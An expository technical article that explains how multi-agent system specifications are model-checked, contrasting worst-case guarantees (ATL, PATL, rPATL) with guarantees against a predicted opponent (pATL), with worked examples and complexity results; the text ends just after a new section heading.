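# Guarantees against every opponent and against a predicted opponent in multi-agent AI specifications

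## What is being specified when several agents act at once?

A multi-agent system consists of several autonomous programs or machines that act in the same environment, such as robots that share a warehouse or cars that meet at a junction. A formal specification for such a system states precisely what some of the agents must be able to bring about. Engineers write it in a logic so that an algorithm can check it against a mathematical model of the system, a procedure called model checking.

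If a program runs alone, its specification only has to describe what the program does. When other agents act too, the outcome also depends on their choices, so the specification has to define which of those choices it covers. *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a strict specification, in which a vehicle's control software can always stop safely with probability at least 0.99, whatever other road users do. A more lenient specification would start from an estimate of how other road users behave and require the 0.99 only if they behave that way. The two kinds of specification need different logics and checking algorithms, and they fail in different circumstances.

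### The model

Guarantees against every opponent and guarantees against a predicted opponent can both use the same kind of model, the concurrent game structure. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman define it in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* as having a finite set of agents and a finite set of states. Each state is labeled with the facts that hold there, such as "the message has arrived", and every agent has at least one available action in each state. A transition function takes the current state and one action from each agent, and returns the next state. The agents choose simultaneously, so none sees the others' choices before making its own. Turn-based games are the special case in which only one agent has a real choice in any given state.

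These models grow quickly as agents are added, because multiplying the number of actions available to each agent gives the number of joint actions in a state. Ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions.

Chen and Lu's *Probabilistic Alternating-Time Temporal Logic and Model Checking Algorithm* uses a transition function that returns a probability distribution over next states, so the model can represent noise and component failure. Kwiatkowska and colleagues call essentially the same model a concurrent stochastic game.

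Jamroga and Penczek give a small example that involves no chance in *Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*. Two robots push a carriage from opposite sides around a ring with three positions, numbered 0, 1 and 2. Each robot either pushes or waits, and both push with the same force. If only one pushes, the carriage moves one position in the direction that robot pushes. If both push or both wait, the carriage stays where it is.

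A specification describes what a chosen group of agents, called the coalition, can achieve. Members of the coalition are called proponents, and all other agents are called opponents, even if they are helpful.

### Goals and strategies

A path is an infinite sequence of states in which each state can follow the one before. Goals are conditions on paths, and four of them do most of the work:

- *Next φ*: φ holds in the state after the current one.
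- *Always φ*: φ holds in every state of the path, including the current one.
- *Eventually φ*: φ holds in some state of the path, now or later.
- *φ until ψ*: ψ holds in some state of the path, and φ holds in every state before it.

"Eventually φ" is the special case of "until" that requires nothing before φ holds. Kwiatkowska and colleagues also put deadlines on "until", for example requiring a robot to reach its destination within 10 steps without crashing on the way.

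A strategy is a rule that gives an agent's action in each situation. A memoryless strategy depends only on the current state, while a history-dependent one may depend on the whole sequence of states so far. Either kind can be pure, giving one action each time, or randomised, giving a probability for each available action. Each carriage robot has eight pure memoryless strategies (two actions in each of three states), but infinitely many history-dependent ones.

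Suppose the carriage starts at position 0. Robot 1 cannot guarantee that it reaches position 1, because robot 2 might push whenever robot 1 pushes and wait whenever robot 1 waits. But robot 1 can keep the carriage away from position 1 forever by waiting when the carriage is at position 0 and pushing when it is at position 2. At position 0 the carriage then either stays or moves to 2, and at position 2 it either stays or moves back to 0.

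The meaning of "every opponent" depends on which strategies are allowed, and authors differ on this. Chen and Lu allow randomised, history-dependent strategies on both sides. Alur and colleagues use pure strategies that can depend on the full history, although they note that memoryless ones suffice for the four goals above in a finite model. In *What Agents Can Probably Enforce*, Bulling and Jamroga allow the proponents only pure memoryless strategies.

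### What remains once strategies are fixed

Fix a strategy for every agent and nobody has anything left to decide. If all the strategies are memoryless, what remains is a Markov chain, a random process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. (History-dependent strategies also leave a random process, but one has to keep track of the history to compute its probabilities.) Write $h_j$ for the history up to step $j$, $\sigma_i(h_j)(a)$ for the probability that agent $i$ then picks action $a$, and $\delta$ for the transition function. A run through states $q_0, \dots, q_m$, in which agent $i$ takes action $a_j^i$ at step $j$ and $a_j$ is the joint action, has probability

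$$\prod_{j=0}^{m-1}\Big(\prod_i \sigma_i(h_j)(a_j^i)\Big)\cdot \delta(q_j,a_j)(q_{j+1}).$$

The probability of each step is the product of the probabilities of the agents' individual choices and the probability that this joint action leads to the next state. The probability of a goal is the total probability of the paths that satisfy it. If the strategies are pure and the transitions deterministic, there is only one path, so the goal has probability 0 or 1.

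Now fix only the opponents' behaviour. What remains is a Markov decision process, a model with one decision-maker and chance. Bulling and Jamroga build it by treating the coalition as a single player and averaging over the opponents' actions. If $\beta(q)(b)$ is the probability that the opponents take joint action $b$ in state $q$, then the proponents' joint action $a$ leads from $q$ to $q'$ with probability

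$$P(q' \mid q,a)=\sum_b \beta(q)(b)\cdot\delta(q,a,b)(q').$$

This model represents the opponents only through its transition probabilities. Their behaviour can vary with the state, so they can react to past events that the state records. They cannot react to the proponents' choice of strategy, because $\beta$ stays the same whichever strategy the proponents adopt. This simplification turns a game into an ordinary optimisation problem, but it also causes much of the trouble with predicted opponents.

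### The channel example

Bulling and Jamroga illustrate their logic with an abstract two-agent game, which can be pictured as a choice of radio channels. Agent 1 wants to get a message through. The agents each pick channel 1 or channel 2 at the same time, and the message gets through if they pick the same one.

| | Agent 2 picks channel 1 | Agent 2 picks channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 picks channel 1 | message passes | message lost |
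| Agent 1 picks channel 2 | message lost | message passes |

Suppose past observation suggests that agent 2 picks channel 2 in seven rounds out of ten. The prediction is then 0.3 for channel 1 and 0.7 for channel 2. Agent 1's best response to this prediction is to pick channel 2, which succeeds with probability 0.7. Randomising does not help, because if agent 1 picks channel 2 with probability $x$, it succeeds with probability $0.7x + 0.3(1-x)$, which is largest at $x = 1$.

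Agent 2 may be a partner who wants to receive the message, or a jammer who wants to stop it but has to guess which channel to avoid. The table is the same in both cases, because a concurrent game structure records what agents can do and what results, but not what they prefer. Information about agent 2's intentions can therefore enter only through the prediction.

The two agents can produce either outcome together, but neither can force either one alone. Alur and colleagues describe a game with the same structure, in which player 1 has no pure strategy that brings about the goal and player 2 has none that prevents it. This happens because the agents choose simultaneously. If they took turns, whoever moved second would decide the result.

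### Two demands

The strict requirement, a worst-case guarantee, is that the proponents have one strategy that meets the goal, or meets it with at least the stated probability, against every opponent strategy in the model.

The order of the words matters here because a worst-case guarantee needs one strategy that the proponents can commit to before they learn anything about the opponents' strategy. Agent 1 wins by picking the same channel as agent 2, but to be sure of matching it, agent 1 would have to know agent 2's pick in advance. No single choice of channel wins against both picks, so agent 1 has no worst-case guarantee.

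The lenient demand, called a predicted-opponent guarantee, is that some strategy works with probability $p$ against a given prediction. A prediction is a probability distribution over what the opponents will do, fixed before anyone evaluates the proponents' strategy. In the channel example, agent 1 has a predicted-opponent guarantee with $p = 0.7$.

Bulling and Jamroga argue for the second demand because the other agents may be friendly or indifferent, or may know too little to choose the most harmful response. They first consider counting the opponent responses against which a strategy succeeds. That amounts to predicting that all responses are equally likely, which is a strong assumption, and they prefer to let the modeller supply a distribution from statistics or learning.

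Three logics express these demands, and two have confusingly similar names. Alur and colleagues' alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) expresses worst-case guarantees without probabilities. Chen and Lu's PATL adds probabilities and still quantifies over every opponent. Bulling and Jamroga's pATL expresses guarantees against a predicted opponent.

A probability threshold can therefore mean different things. In the vehicle example, the 0.99 threshold allows for noise in the model and perhaps randomness in the controller, and it applies whatever the modelled road users do. In the channel game, there is no noise and agent 1 plays a pure strategy, so the 0.7 comes entirely from a belief about agent 2.

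### Sound specifications

Here, a specification is *sound* if a system that meets it in the model has the intended property, with at least the stated probability, when it is deployed. In logic, a proof system is sound if every formula it can derive is true in every model of the logic, which a mathematician can prove once and for all. The soundness of a specification also depends on the world. In the channel example, a model checker can correctly confirm the 0.7, but agent 1 will still lose 60% of its messages if the real agent 2 picks channel 2 only 40% of the time.

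A specification can be unsound because its formula doesn't capture what was intended. Alur and colleagues discuss the memory-consistency protocol of the Gigamax multiprocessor, which was meant to prevent any processor from being permanently blocked from a memory cell. The original formula, in an older logic without strategies, required only that the processors could always cooperate to let a given processor eventually get access. A design that allowed the others to lock that processor out forever could have passed. The ATL version requires that the processor can get access whatever the others do.

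The other way is that the model misses something about the world. This can also break worst-case guarantees, because "every opponent" means every opponent strategy built from the actions in the model. Robot 1's plan for keeping the carriage away from position 1 relies on the two robots pushing equally hard. If robot 2 can push harder, it can overpower robot 1 at position 2 and move the carriage to position 1.

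The action missing from a model can be subtler than extra force, such as a move that depends on what another agent is about to do. Alur and colleagues compare two models of a process that sets a variable x while its environment sets a variable y. In the first model, the environment can make y true or false. In the second, it can also give y the value that x is about to take, or the opposite value. Both models allow exactly the same sequences of states, but only in the second can the environment keep x and y equal at all times.

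The same change has a large effect in the channel example if agent 2's radio can sense which channel agent 1 is using before choosing its own. In the original game, agent 1 could choose a channel by tossing a fair coin and get half its messages through, no matter which channel agent 2 picked. A jammer that senses the channel and takes the other one stops every message, while a partner with the same radio receives every message. The list of possible outcomes is the same with or without sensing, so an engineer who checked the model only against such a list would not notice the error.

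Whether a guarantee holds also depends on what the agents can observe. Basic ATL assumes that every agent always knows the current state. Jamroga and Penczek also consider a version of the carriage in which robot 1 sees only the colour of the floor, and positions 0 and 2 have the same colour. Robot 1's plan was to wait at one of these positions and push at the other. It can no longer tell them apart, so the guarantee is lost even though nobody's actions have changed.

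Bulling and Jamroga acknowledge this dependence in passing. They consider worst-case reasoning essential where nothing can be allowed to go wrong, "provided that the assumptions being made are correct".

For a worst-case guarantee, a modeller who is unsure what the opponents can do can safely give them more actions than they probably have. The extra actions can only lower the probability that the proponents can secure, and any guarantee that remains still holds if the real opponents are weaker. A pessimistic prediction does not give the same protection. The least favourable prediction for agent 1 is that agent 2 splits evenly between the channels, and against it the pure strategy "always channel 2" has a guarantee of 0.5. If agent 2 in fact always picks channel 1, that strategy never gets a message through.

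## What does a guarantee against every opponent say, and how is it checked?

In ATL, the formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ is true in a state if the coalition A can enforce the goal ψ from there, whatever the other agents do. Alur and colleagues define this through sets of paths. Take a starting state $q$ and a set of strategies $F_A$, one for each member of A. The set $out(q,F_A)$ contains every path from $q$ on which the members of A follow these strategies and the other agents take any actions available to them. The definition is then

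$$q \models \langle\langle A\rangle\rangle\psi \quad\text{iff}\quad \exists F_A\ \ \forall \lambda\in out(q,F_A):\ \lambda\models\psi,$$

where $\lambda$ is a path and $\models$ means "satisfies".

Because "there exist strategies" comes before "for all paths", A must choose strategies that work on every path. The set contains every path that the opponents' choices could produce, including paths they would reach only by luck or perfect coordination, and the definition doesn't mention their strategies. So it makes no difference whether A faces one opponent or ten who act together. The opponents also in effect know A's strategy, because if any sequence of their actions defeats it, the resulting path is in the set and the formula is false.

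Alur and colleagues also describe the definition as a game. In each round, a protagonist chooses actions for A, and then an antagonist chooses actions for the other agents. In the channel example the agents choose at the same time, but a pure strategy fixes agent 1's channel in advance, so an opponent who knows the strategy can respond as if it moved second.

ATL also has a weaker operator, Bψ, which is true if the agents in B have no strategy that makes ψ fail on every path. If A can enforce ψ, the remaining agents cannot avoid it, but the converse can fail when agents choose simultaneously, as in the channel example. So unless the model is turn-based, checking that the opponents cannot block a goal does not show that the proponents can reach it.

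### Cooperation, opposition and added components

If the coalition is empty, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ψ is true if ψ holds on every path, and if the coalition contains all agents, the formula is true if ψ holds on some path. These cases correspond to the quantifiers "on all paths" (∀) and "on some path" (∃) in computation tree logic (CTL), an older logic for systems considered as a whole.

The memory-access requirement for the Gigamax multiprocessor shows how much lies between them. Write □ for "always" and ◇ for "eventually". The original CTL formula and the ATL formula for processor $a$ are

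$$\forall\Box(\exists\Diamond\,read\ \wedge\ \exists\Diamond\,write)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \forall\Box(\langle\langle a\rangle\rangle\Diamond\,read\ \wedge\ \langle\langle a\rangle\rangle\Diamond\,write).$$

Alur and colleagues call the first "collaborative possibility" and the second "adversarial possibility". If another processor can either hold a lock on the memory cell forever or release it, only the first formula is true.

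The ATL formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩◇φ also continues to hold when engineers build a larger system around a component that satisfies it. When they analyse component $a$ alone, its environment can do anything the model permits. Adding a second component restricts the environment to some of those behaviours, so the set of paths in the definition can only shrink, and every remaining path still reaches φ. The formula ∃◇φ may fail in the larger system, because the path that reaches φ may depend on environment actions that the other components don't perform.

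This argument holds only if the original environment could do whatever the new component does. In the earlier example with the variables $x$ and $y$, a guarantee checked against an environment that chooses $y$ independently does not cover a new component that copies the next value of $x$.

Worst-case guarantees also combine with one another. Suppose one component can secure its goal with probability at least 0.99 whatever the rest of the system does, and a second component can do the same for a different goal. If both run their strategies, each goal fails with probability at most 0.01, so both succeed with probability at least 0.98. Neither designer has to know the other's strategy. (Components that succeed only if their neighbours behave in a certain way need assume-guarantee rules, which come up later in connection with predictions.)

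### Checking an ATL formula

The checking algorithm rests on a single operation. Given a coalition A and a set of states ρ, Pre(A, ρ) is the set of states from which A can force the next state to be in ρ. To test a state, the algorithm looks for a joint action of A that leads into ρ for every joint action of the opponents. To check ⟨⟨A⟩⟩◇φ, it then proceeds as follows:

1. Start with the set of states where φ holds.
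2. Add every state from which A can force the next state into the current set.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.

The states in the final set, called a fixed point, are exactly those where the formula is true. The computation also produces a strategy. In each state, A takes the joint action that got the state into the set, which moves the system at least one round closer to φ. For "φ until ψ", the algorithm starts from ψ and only adds states where φ holds. For "always φ", it starts with all states where φ holds and removes those from which A cannot force the system to stay in the set. If a formula contains other formulas, the algorithm evaluates the innermost ones first and treats their results like ordinary labels on states.

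Alur and colleagues give a small model of a railway crossing that serves as a convenient example. It has four states: the train is outside the gate, has requested entry, has received permission, or is inside. The train chooses the next move when it is outside or has permission. The controller chooses when the train has requested entry or is inside, and it can grant, deny or delay a request.

To check whether the train can make sure it eventually gets in, the algorithm starts with the state "inside" and adds "has permission", because the train can enter from there. It cannot add "has requested entry", because the controller may deny the request. It cannot add "outside" either, because the train can only stay there or make a request. The computation stops with two states, so a train that starts outside has no guarantee of getting in. If the train and the controller form a coalition, the same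 procedure adds "has requested entry" in the second round and "outside" in the third, so the formula is true in every state.

Designers may find it too pessimistic to assume that a controller could refuse every request forever. Alur and colleagues address this with fairness constraints, which exclude some opponent behaviour without giving it a probability. Under a strong fairness constraint, a controller that faces infinitely many requests must grant infinitely many of them, so the train can guarantee a win by continuing to ask. A weak fairness constraint only requires the controller to act on a request that stays open without interruption. The controller can satisfy it by denying each request immediately, so the train still has no guarantee.

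### What checking costs

Checking an ATL formula of length $\ell$ on a model with $m$ transitions takes time proportional to $m\cdot\ell$, as it does for CTL. But $m$ can be enormous. The number of joint actions grows as agents are added, and the number of states is usually exponential in the length of the program or circuit description that the model comes from. For example, twenty on-off variables give about a million states.

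Richer goals can take far more time to check. In ATL, every temporal operator directly follows a coalition operator, so one coalition operator can apply to "eventually granted" but not to a combination of such conditions. The extended logic ATL* allows combinations, such as "the agent can ensure that either requests eventually stop or grants never stop". Checking ATL* is complete for doubly exponential time, which means that some instances need time on the order of $2^{2^{n}}$ for inputs of size $n$. This growth comes from the length of the formula. If that length is fixed, the time is still polynomial in the size of the model.

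Alur and colleagues show that checking can still be done in polynomial time with weak fairness constraints, but is PSPACE-complete with strong ones. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

If agents see only part of the current state but remember everything they have seen, no algorithm can decide ATL for coalitions in general, even in turn-based models. Alur and colleagues credit the underlying result to Mihalis Yannakakis. The difficulty comes from coordinating several agents who have seen different things. The problem can be decided in exponential time for coalitions with a single member.

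### Adding probability

In Chen and Lu's PATL, both the model's transitions and the agents' strategies can involve chance. Write B for all agents outside A, and $P_q^{\sigma_A,\sigma_B}(\psi)$ for the probability of ψ from state $q$ when A follows $\sigma_A$ and B follows $\sigma_B$. Then

$$q\models\langle\langle A\rangle\rangle[\psi]_{\ge d}\quad\text{iff}\quad \exists\sigma_A\ \forall\sigma_B:\ P_q^{\sigma_A,\sigma_B}(\psi)\ge d.$$

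The order of quantifiers is the same as in ATL, but knowing the proponents' strategy now helps the opponents less, because they know the probabilities with which A chooses its actions but not which actions it will choose.

In the channel example, agent 1 has no guarantee under ATL. Under PATL, it can guarantee success with probability 1/2 by tossing a fair coin, even if a jammer knows about the coin. No other strategy guarantees more, because if agent 1 picks channel 1 with probability $x$, its guaranteed probability of success is only the smaller of $x$ and $1-x$, which is largest at $x=1/2$.

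The worst-case value of a goal is the highest probability that A can secure in this way, exactly or as nearly as it likes:

$$\mathrm{val}_A(q)=\sup_{\sigma_A}\ \inf_{\sigma_B}\ P_q^{\sigma_A,\sigma_B}(\psi).$$

The supremum (sup) is the least upper bound of a set of numbers, and the infimum (inf) is the greatest lower bound. Neither has to be a member of the set.

To check a PATL formula, Chen and Lu turn the model into a game between two players. The first player's actions are the joint actions of A, the second player's are those of B, and the transition probabilities stay the same. Chen and Lu then appeal to a known decision procedure for such games. Working tools usually apply value iteration. This method keeps an estimate $v(q)$ of the value in each state, starting with 1 where the goal already holds and 0 elsewhere, and repeatedly improves the estimate by looking one step ahead:

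$$v_{n+1}(q)=\max_{x}\ \min_{b}\ \sum_{a} x(a)\sum_{q'}\delta(q,a,b)(q')\,v_n(q').$$

Here $x$ is a probability distribution over A's joint actions $a$, and $b$ is a joint action of the opponents. Each update uses linear programming to solve a one-round game whose payoff matrix has a row for each $a$ and a column for each $b$. For an "eventually" goal, $v_n$ is the highest probability of succeeding within $n$ steps that A can guarantee, so the estimates approach the true value from below.

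Suppose agent 1 can resend a lost message as often as it likes. Let $v$ be the current estimate of the value while the message is undelivered. An attempt is then worth 1 if the channels match and $v$ if they differ, so choosing a channel with a fair coin guarantees $(1+v)/2$. Starting from 0, the estimates are 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, approaching 1. Agent 1 attains this limit by flipping the coin on every attempt, because each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2, so the message eventually gets through with probability 1.

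### Values that no strategy attains

Chen and Lu point out that some games have no optimal strategy, although the proponents can come as close to the value as they like. The usual example is "hide or run", from work on concurrent reachability games. A runner hiding behind a hill wants to get home dry, and an opponent has a single snowball. In each round the runner hides or runs while the opponent waits or throws.

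| | Opponent waits | Opponent throws |
|---|---|---|
| Runner hides | another round | snowball gone, runner gets home |
| Runner runs | runner gets home | runner is hit |

Suppose the runner runs with probability 0.01 in each round. An opponent who throws hits the runner with probability 0.01, and an opponent who never throws lets the runner get home eventually. The runner therefore gets home with probability at least 0.99, and running with a smaller probability brings this guarantee as close to 1 as desired. But no strategy guarantees exactly 1. If the runner might run in some round, the opponent can throw in that round and has some chance of a hit. If there is no such round, the opponent can wait forever, and the runner never gets home.

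If value iteration's current estimate is $v$, the one-round game has value $1/(2-v)$, which becomes the next estimate. The estimates are therefore 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. As they approach 1, the runner's best probability of running shrinks towards 0. At $v=1$, the best choice in the one-round game is to hide for certain, but a runner who does that in every round stays behind the hill. The values in the limit therefore do not by themselves give a usable strategy.

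Convergence is also slow. The estimate takes 99 rounds to reach 0.99, compared with seven for the resent message. In *Randomise Alone, Reach as a Team*, Brice, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) stop their value iteration when no estimate changes by more than 0.0001. Here, that rule would stop the computation after 100 rounds with an error of about 0.01, a hundred times the tolerance. They acknowledge that their method has no certified stopping rule, and they cite a result that some two-player games need a doubly exponential number of rounds for a good approximation. The error is at least safe for a worst-case guarantee, because an estimate from below never exceeds the true value.

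### When the value equals the threshold

Since a value may or may not be attainable, comparing it with the threshold $d$ does not always settle a PATL formula. Chen and Lu's Lemma 4 states that a formula with "at least $d$" or "more than $d$" is true exactly if the value is strictly greater than $d$. The lemma is correct whenever the value and the threshold differ. If they are equal, it always gives the answer "no", which is sometimes wrong:

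| Requirement | Value | True under the PATL definition? | Answer from Lemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 gets the message through with probability at least 1/2 | 1/2 | yes | no |
| The runner gets home with probability at least 1 | 1 | no | no |
| The opponent keeps the runner from ever getting home, with probability above 0 | 0 | yes | no |

As the first two rows show, replacing "strictly greater" with "at least" would correct the channel example but give the wrong answer for the runner.

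The third row is less obvious, because the opponent has to prevent something forever. Let the opponent throw with probability 1/4 in the first round, 1/8 in the second, 1/16 in the third and so on. These probabilities add up to 1/2, so with probability at least 1/2 the opponent never throws, and a runner who only hides then never gets home. A runner who might run in some round has a chance of being hit in that round. The opponent therefore has some chance of success against every strategy of the runner, but the runner can make this chance as small as it likes, so the value is 0. The opponent needs unlimited memory because the probability of throwing has to depend on the round number. Brice and colleagues note that "always" goals can require unlimited memory even with only two players.

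The algorithm that Chen and Lu sketch has the same problem, and it also needs a clarification. It checks whether the value lies in an interval just below the threshold, then whether it lies in one just above, and returns "yes" only in the second case. Read literally with narrow intervals, it would return "no" for a value far above the threshold. The intervals have to be wide enough to cover everything from 0 to 1.

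For most thresholds, this distinction doesn't matter in practice. If a vehicle has to stop safely with probability 0.99, an engineer can check for 0.991 to leave a margin. But a designer who wants success with probability 1 cannot raise the threshold, and lowering it changes the requirement. Randomised ATL, another extension of ATL, therefore has separate operators for "almost sure" success, where one strategy succeeds with probability 1, and "limit sure" success, where strategies can bring the probability arbitrarily close to 1. Resending the message achieves both, but the runner can achieve only limit sure success.

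### Teams that randomise separately

When strategies are random, reducing a coalition to one player implicitly assumes that its agents all see a coin toss that the opponents don't. A single player can toss one coin to choose between "both left" and "both right", but two agents need to see the same toss to make matching random choices.

Brice and colleagues illustrate the difference with two robots that must get an object through a sliding door. At each step, an adversary opens the left or the right side, and each robot pushes the object left or right. If both robots push towards the open side, the object goes through. If both push towards the closed side, nothing happens and they try again. If they push in different directions, the object breaks.

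With a shared secret coin, the robots always push the same way and have an even chance of choosing the open side at each step. As with the resent message, they eventually succeed with probability 1. If each robot tosses its own coin, they push in different directions with probability 1/2 at each step, which breaks the object. They get it through with probability 1/4 and leave it where it is with probability 1/4. Because they try again whenever the object hasn't moved, their total probability of success is 1/4 divided by 3/4, or 1/3. Brice and colleagues report that no pair of separately randomised strategies guarantees more.

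Value iteration gives the same number. If $v$ is the current estimate, the most the robots can guarantee in one step is the larger of $(1+v)/4$, from two fair coins, and $v$, from always pushing the same way. Starting from 0, the estimates are 1/4, 5/16, 21/64 and so on, with limit 1/3. Once $v$ is at least 1/3, the second option is at least as good as the first, so the update leaves 1/3 and every higher number unchanged. An algorithm that accepted any solution to the one-step equation could therefore return 1, and starting from 0 prevents this.

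The order of the quantifiers now matters even with randomised strategies. When two single players face each other, the value is the same whichever player reveals its strategy first. The robots, however, would do much better if the adversary had to reveal its strategy first. They could always both push towards the side more likely to be open, without flipping coins, and would succeed with probability 1.

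PATL is ambiguous about whether the members of a coalition share randomness. Chen and Lu define a coalition strategy as one strategy per agent, each with its own randomness, which gives the robots 1/3. Their reduction to two players lets the coalition randomise over joint actions, which gives 1. Brice and colleagues suspect that Chen and Lu introduced shared randomness inadvertently, and they find the same ambiguity in later work. They also dispute the complexity bound for PATL, arguing that translating temporal formulas into the kind of game Chen and Lu use can take more than polynomial time. That objection seems to apply more to the extended logic PATL*, because each PATL goal contains only one temporal operator and is easy to translate.

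The opponents don't have this limitation. Once the team has fixed its strategies, finding the most harmful response is an ordinary optimisation problem with a deterministic solution. Opponents following a fixed plan don't need a shared source of randomness, so it is safe to treat them as one player.

For teams without shared randomness, Brice and colleagues prove several results about "eventually" goals:

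- If a team can secure a probability strictly above a threshold, it can do so with memoryless strategies. The same is true of success with probability 1.
- Deciding whether a team can exceed a threshold reduces to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in the real numbers. This can be done with a polynomial amount of memory.
- The threshold problem is NP-hard, which makes a polynomial-time algorithm very unlikely, even with three players and three states.
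- Deciding whether a team can succeed with probability 1 is NP-complete. With shared randomness, this problem can be solved in polynomial time.

The proof of hardness works like questioning two suspects in separate rooms. The team claims to have a numbered list of $k$ points in a network that are all connected to one another. In each round, each member names a point and its number on the list, and the opponent picks two numbers to check. When the members' numbers are the ones picked, the team wins if its answers are consistent and loses if they are not. Otherwise, they play another round. A team with a genuine list can win with probability 1, while a team without one can guarantee a winning probability of at most 3/4. Working out the best probability the team can guarantee therefore means deciding whether such a list exists, which is a standard NP-complete problem.

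Restricting "every opponent" to memoryless opponents can make the game more complicated, because the team may then benefit from memory. In a game constructed by Brice and colleagues, the team does better with memory because it can wait, observe how often the opponent takes each action and then respond. Waiting would reveal nothing reliable about an opponent with unlimited memory.

They also wrote a solver and tested it on problems that include sensors sending packets over jammed radio channels. Encoding a whole game as one system of equations did not solve even small instances within ten minutes. Value iteration with a fast numerical optimiser solved the largest instances. The optimiser may miss the best strategy in a single step, but the result is then too low, so it is still a safe guarantee. A different encoding, used for success with probability 1, handled games with more than 97,000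 transitions.

The proposed logic, Individually Randomised ATL, marks each coalition operator as "shared" or "individual", so the specification records which kind of randomisation is assumed. For teams whose members randomise separately, its checking algorithm does not yet cover limit-sure goals, thresholds of the form "at least $d$", or "always" goals with a probability threshold. These cases remain open.

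For a team of AI agents or robots, this assumption is easy to overlook because common tools make it automatically. Someone who verifies the two robots with such a tool would get a guarantee of 1, although the robots can secure only 1/3. The designer can remove the gap by giving both robots the same secret random seed before they start, but then the guarantee holds only while the opponents don't know the seed.

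### rPATL and PRISM-games

The problems with unattained values and separate randomness both disappear in turn-based models, where only one agent chooses in each state. Randomising then gives no advantage for "eventually" goals, and some pure memoryless strategy attains the value exactly. *Automatic Verification of Competitive Stochastic Systems*, by Chen, Forejt and colleagues, defines the logic rPATL for these models. The "r" stands for rewards, meaning any quantity that accumulates along a path, such as time, energy or money. For example, an rPATL formula can require that one sensor be able to keep its expected energy use below 75 millijoules whatever three other sensors do.

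In a turn-based game, value iteration picks the action with the highest expected value in the coalition's states and the one with the lowest in the opponents' states, so it doesn't need to solve matrix games. Checking the probability formulas of rPATL is in both NP and co-NP, and whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists is a long-standing open question. In practice, value iteration works on large models. Chen and colleagues implemented it in PRISM-games, an extension of the widely used probabilistic model checker PRISM.

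They applied the tool to a published scheme for sharing electricity in a neighbourhood. Households generate tasks at random, following a daily demand curve, and the cost of running a task in each time step equals the number of tasks running in that step. A household with a new task starts it immediately if the cost is below an agreed limit, and otherwise starts it with an agreed probability. Earlier simulations had shown that this reduces peak demand and total cost, as long as every household follows the rule.

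Chen and colleagues modelled three days of 16 time steps each, for two to seven households. The model with five households had 743,904 states and took 62 seconds to check. With seven households, the most they could handle, it had 6,241,312 states and took 211 seconds to build and 1,055 seconds to check. They then let a group of households ignore the cost limit and computed how much value per household the group could guarantee itself. Single households and small groups that ignored the limit did better than any larger collaboration, so every household had a reason to ignore it. The simulations had not revealed this because every simulated household kept to the limit.

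To fix the problem, Chen and colleagues let the distribution manager cancel one task per step whenever the cost exceeds the limit. In the revised model, small groups can no longer guarantee themselves more by deviating, and full cooperation becomes the best option. (Whether every household would then want to cooperate given what the others do is a question about equilibria, which needs other kinds of formula.)

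Later versions of PRISM-games also handle simultaneous choices, but Brice and colleagues point out that the tool still treats a coalition as a single player with shared randomness.

### Agents that see only part of the state

In another case study, Chen and colleagues asked how quickly a group of sensors can agree on the best of three targets if the other sensors behave in the worst possible way. They caution that their figures are upper bounds on performance, because the analysis assumes the working sensors know which ones are faulty, and real agents often lack such knowledge.

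Under partial information, checking is even harder with probabilities than it is for ATL. If agents remember everything they observe, checking PATL* is undecidable even for coalitions of one. *Strategic Abilities of Forgetful Agents in Stochastic Environments* (Belardinelli, Jamroga and colleagues, 2023) therefore studies agents without memory. Each agent must take the same action in all states it cannot tell apart, like the carriage robot that sees only the colour of the floor.

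If the coalition is also limited to pure strategies, checking PATL becomes decidable. It is complete for $\Delta_2^P$, the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve if it can call a solver for NP problems. The same problem without probabilities is complete for the same class, so adding probabilities does not raise the complexity class. The algorithm guesses a strategy for the coalition, removes all behaviour that the strategy excludes and merges the remaining agents into one opponent. The result is a Markov decision process, in which the algorithm finds the opponent's most harmful response.

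The merged opponent in this procedure sees the whole state, even if the real opponents don't, so the guarantee is safe but may be lower than necessary. Belardinelli and colleagues prove their result only for coalitions that don't randomise. In the channel example, this restriction removes the whole benefit of PATL, because without randomising, agent 1's guarantee falls back to zero.

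## How is success against a predicted opponent defined and checked?

In the channel example, the strategy "always channel 2" fails under ATL because agent 2 might pick channel 1, but it scores 0.7 under pATL, given the prediction. Bulling and Jamroga call ATL's standard "all-or-nothing" and trace it to von Neumann's maximin rule in game theory, which ranks strategies only by their worst results.

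### Formulas, predictions and scores

In pATL, the formula

$$\langle\langle A\rangle\rangle^{p}_{\omega}\,\gamma$$

is true if the coalition A has a strategy that achieves the goal γ with a success level of at least $p$ when the other agents behave according to ω. The symbol ω is only a name, called a prediction symbol. The numbers are in the model, which extends a concurrent game structure with a function ⟦·⟧ that takes a prediction symbol and a group of agents and returns a behaviour for that group.

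Because predictions have names, one specification can use several of them. An engineer could require a vehicle to stop safely with probability 0.99 under "weekday traffic" and 0.95 under "holiday traffic". Nested coalition operators can also use different predictions, since each operator applies its own prediction to the full model. When new data arrive, the engineer changes the function and checks the same formula again. The answer may change even though the system and the requirement are the same.

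The function assigns behaviours to whole groups, so a prediction can include correlations, such as two opponents usually picking the same channel. But the definition doesn't require the behaviour assigned to a pair to agree with the behaviours assigned to its members. A modeller who uses one symbol with several coalitions has to make sure it describes the same expectation each time.

A success measure then takes a strategy $s_A$, the predicted behaviour of the group B of all agents outside A, a state and a goal, and returns a number between 0 and 1. The central definition is

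$$q\models\langle\langle A\rangle\rangle^{p}_{\omega}\gamma\quad\text{iff}\quad \exists s_A:\ \mathrm{success}(s_A,⟦\omega⟧_B,q,\gamma)\ge p.$$

The prediction replaces "for every opponent strategy", so only the quantifier over the proponents' strategies remains. In a finite model, the proponents have finitely many pure memoryless strategies, so one of these strategies attains the highest score. The formula is therefore true exactly when that score is at least $p$, and PATL's difficulty with values that no strategy attains does not arise.

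### Minimum, average and maximum

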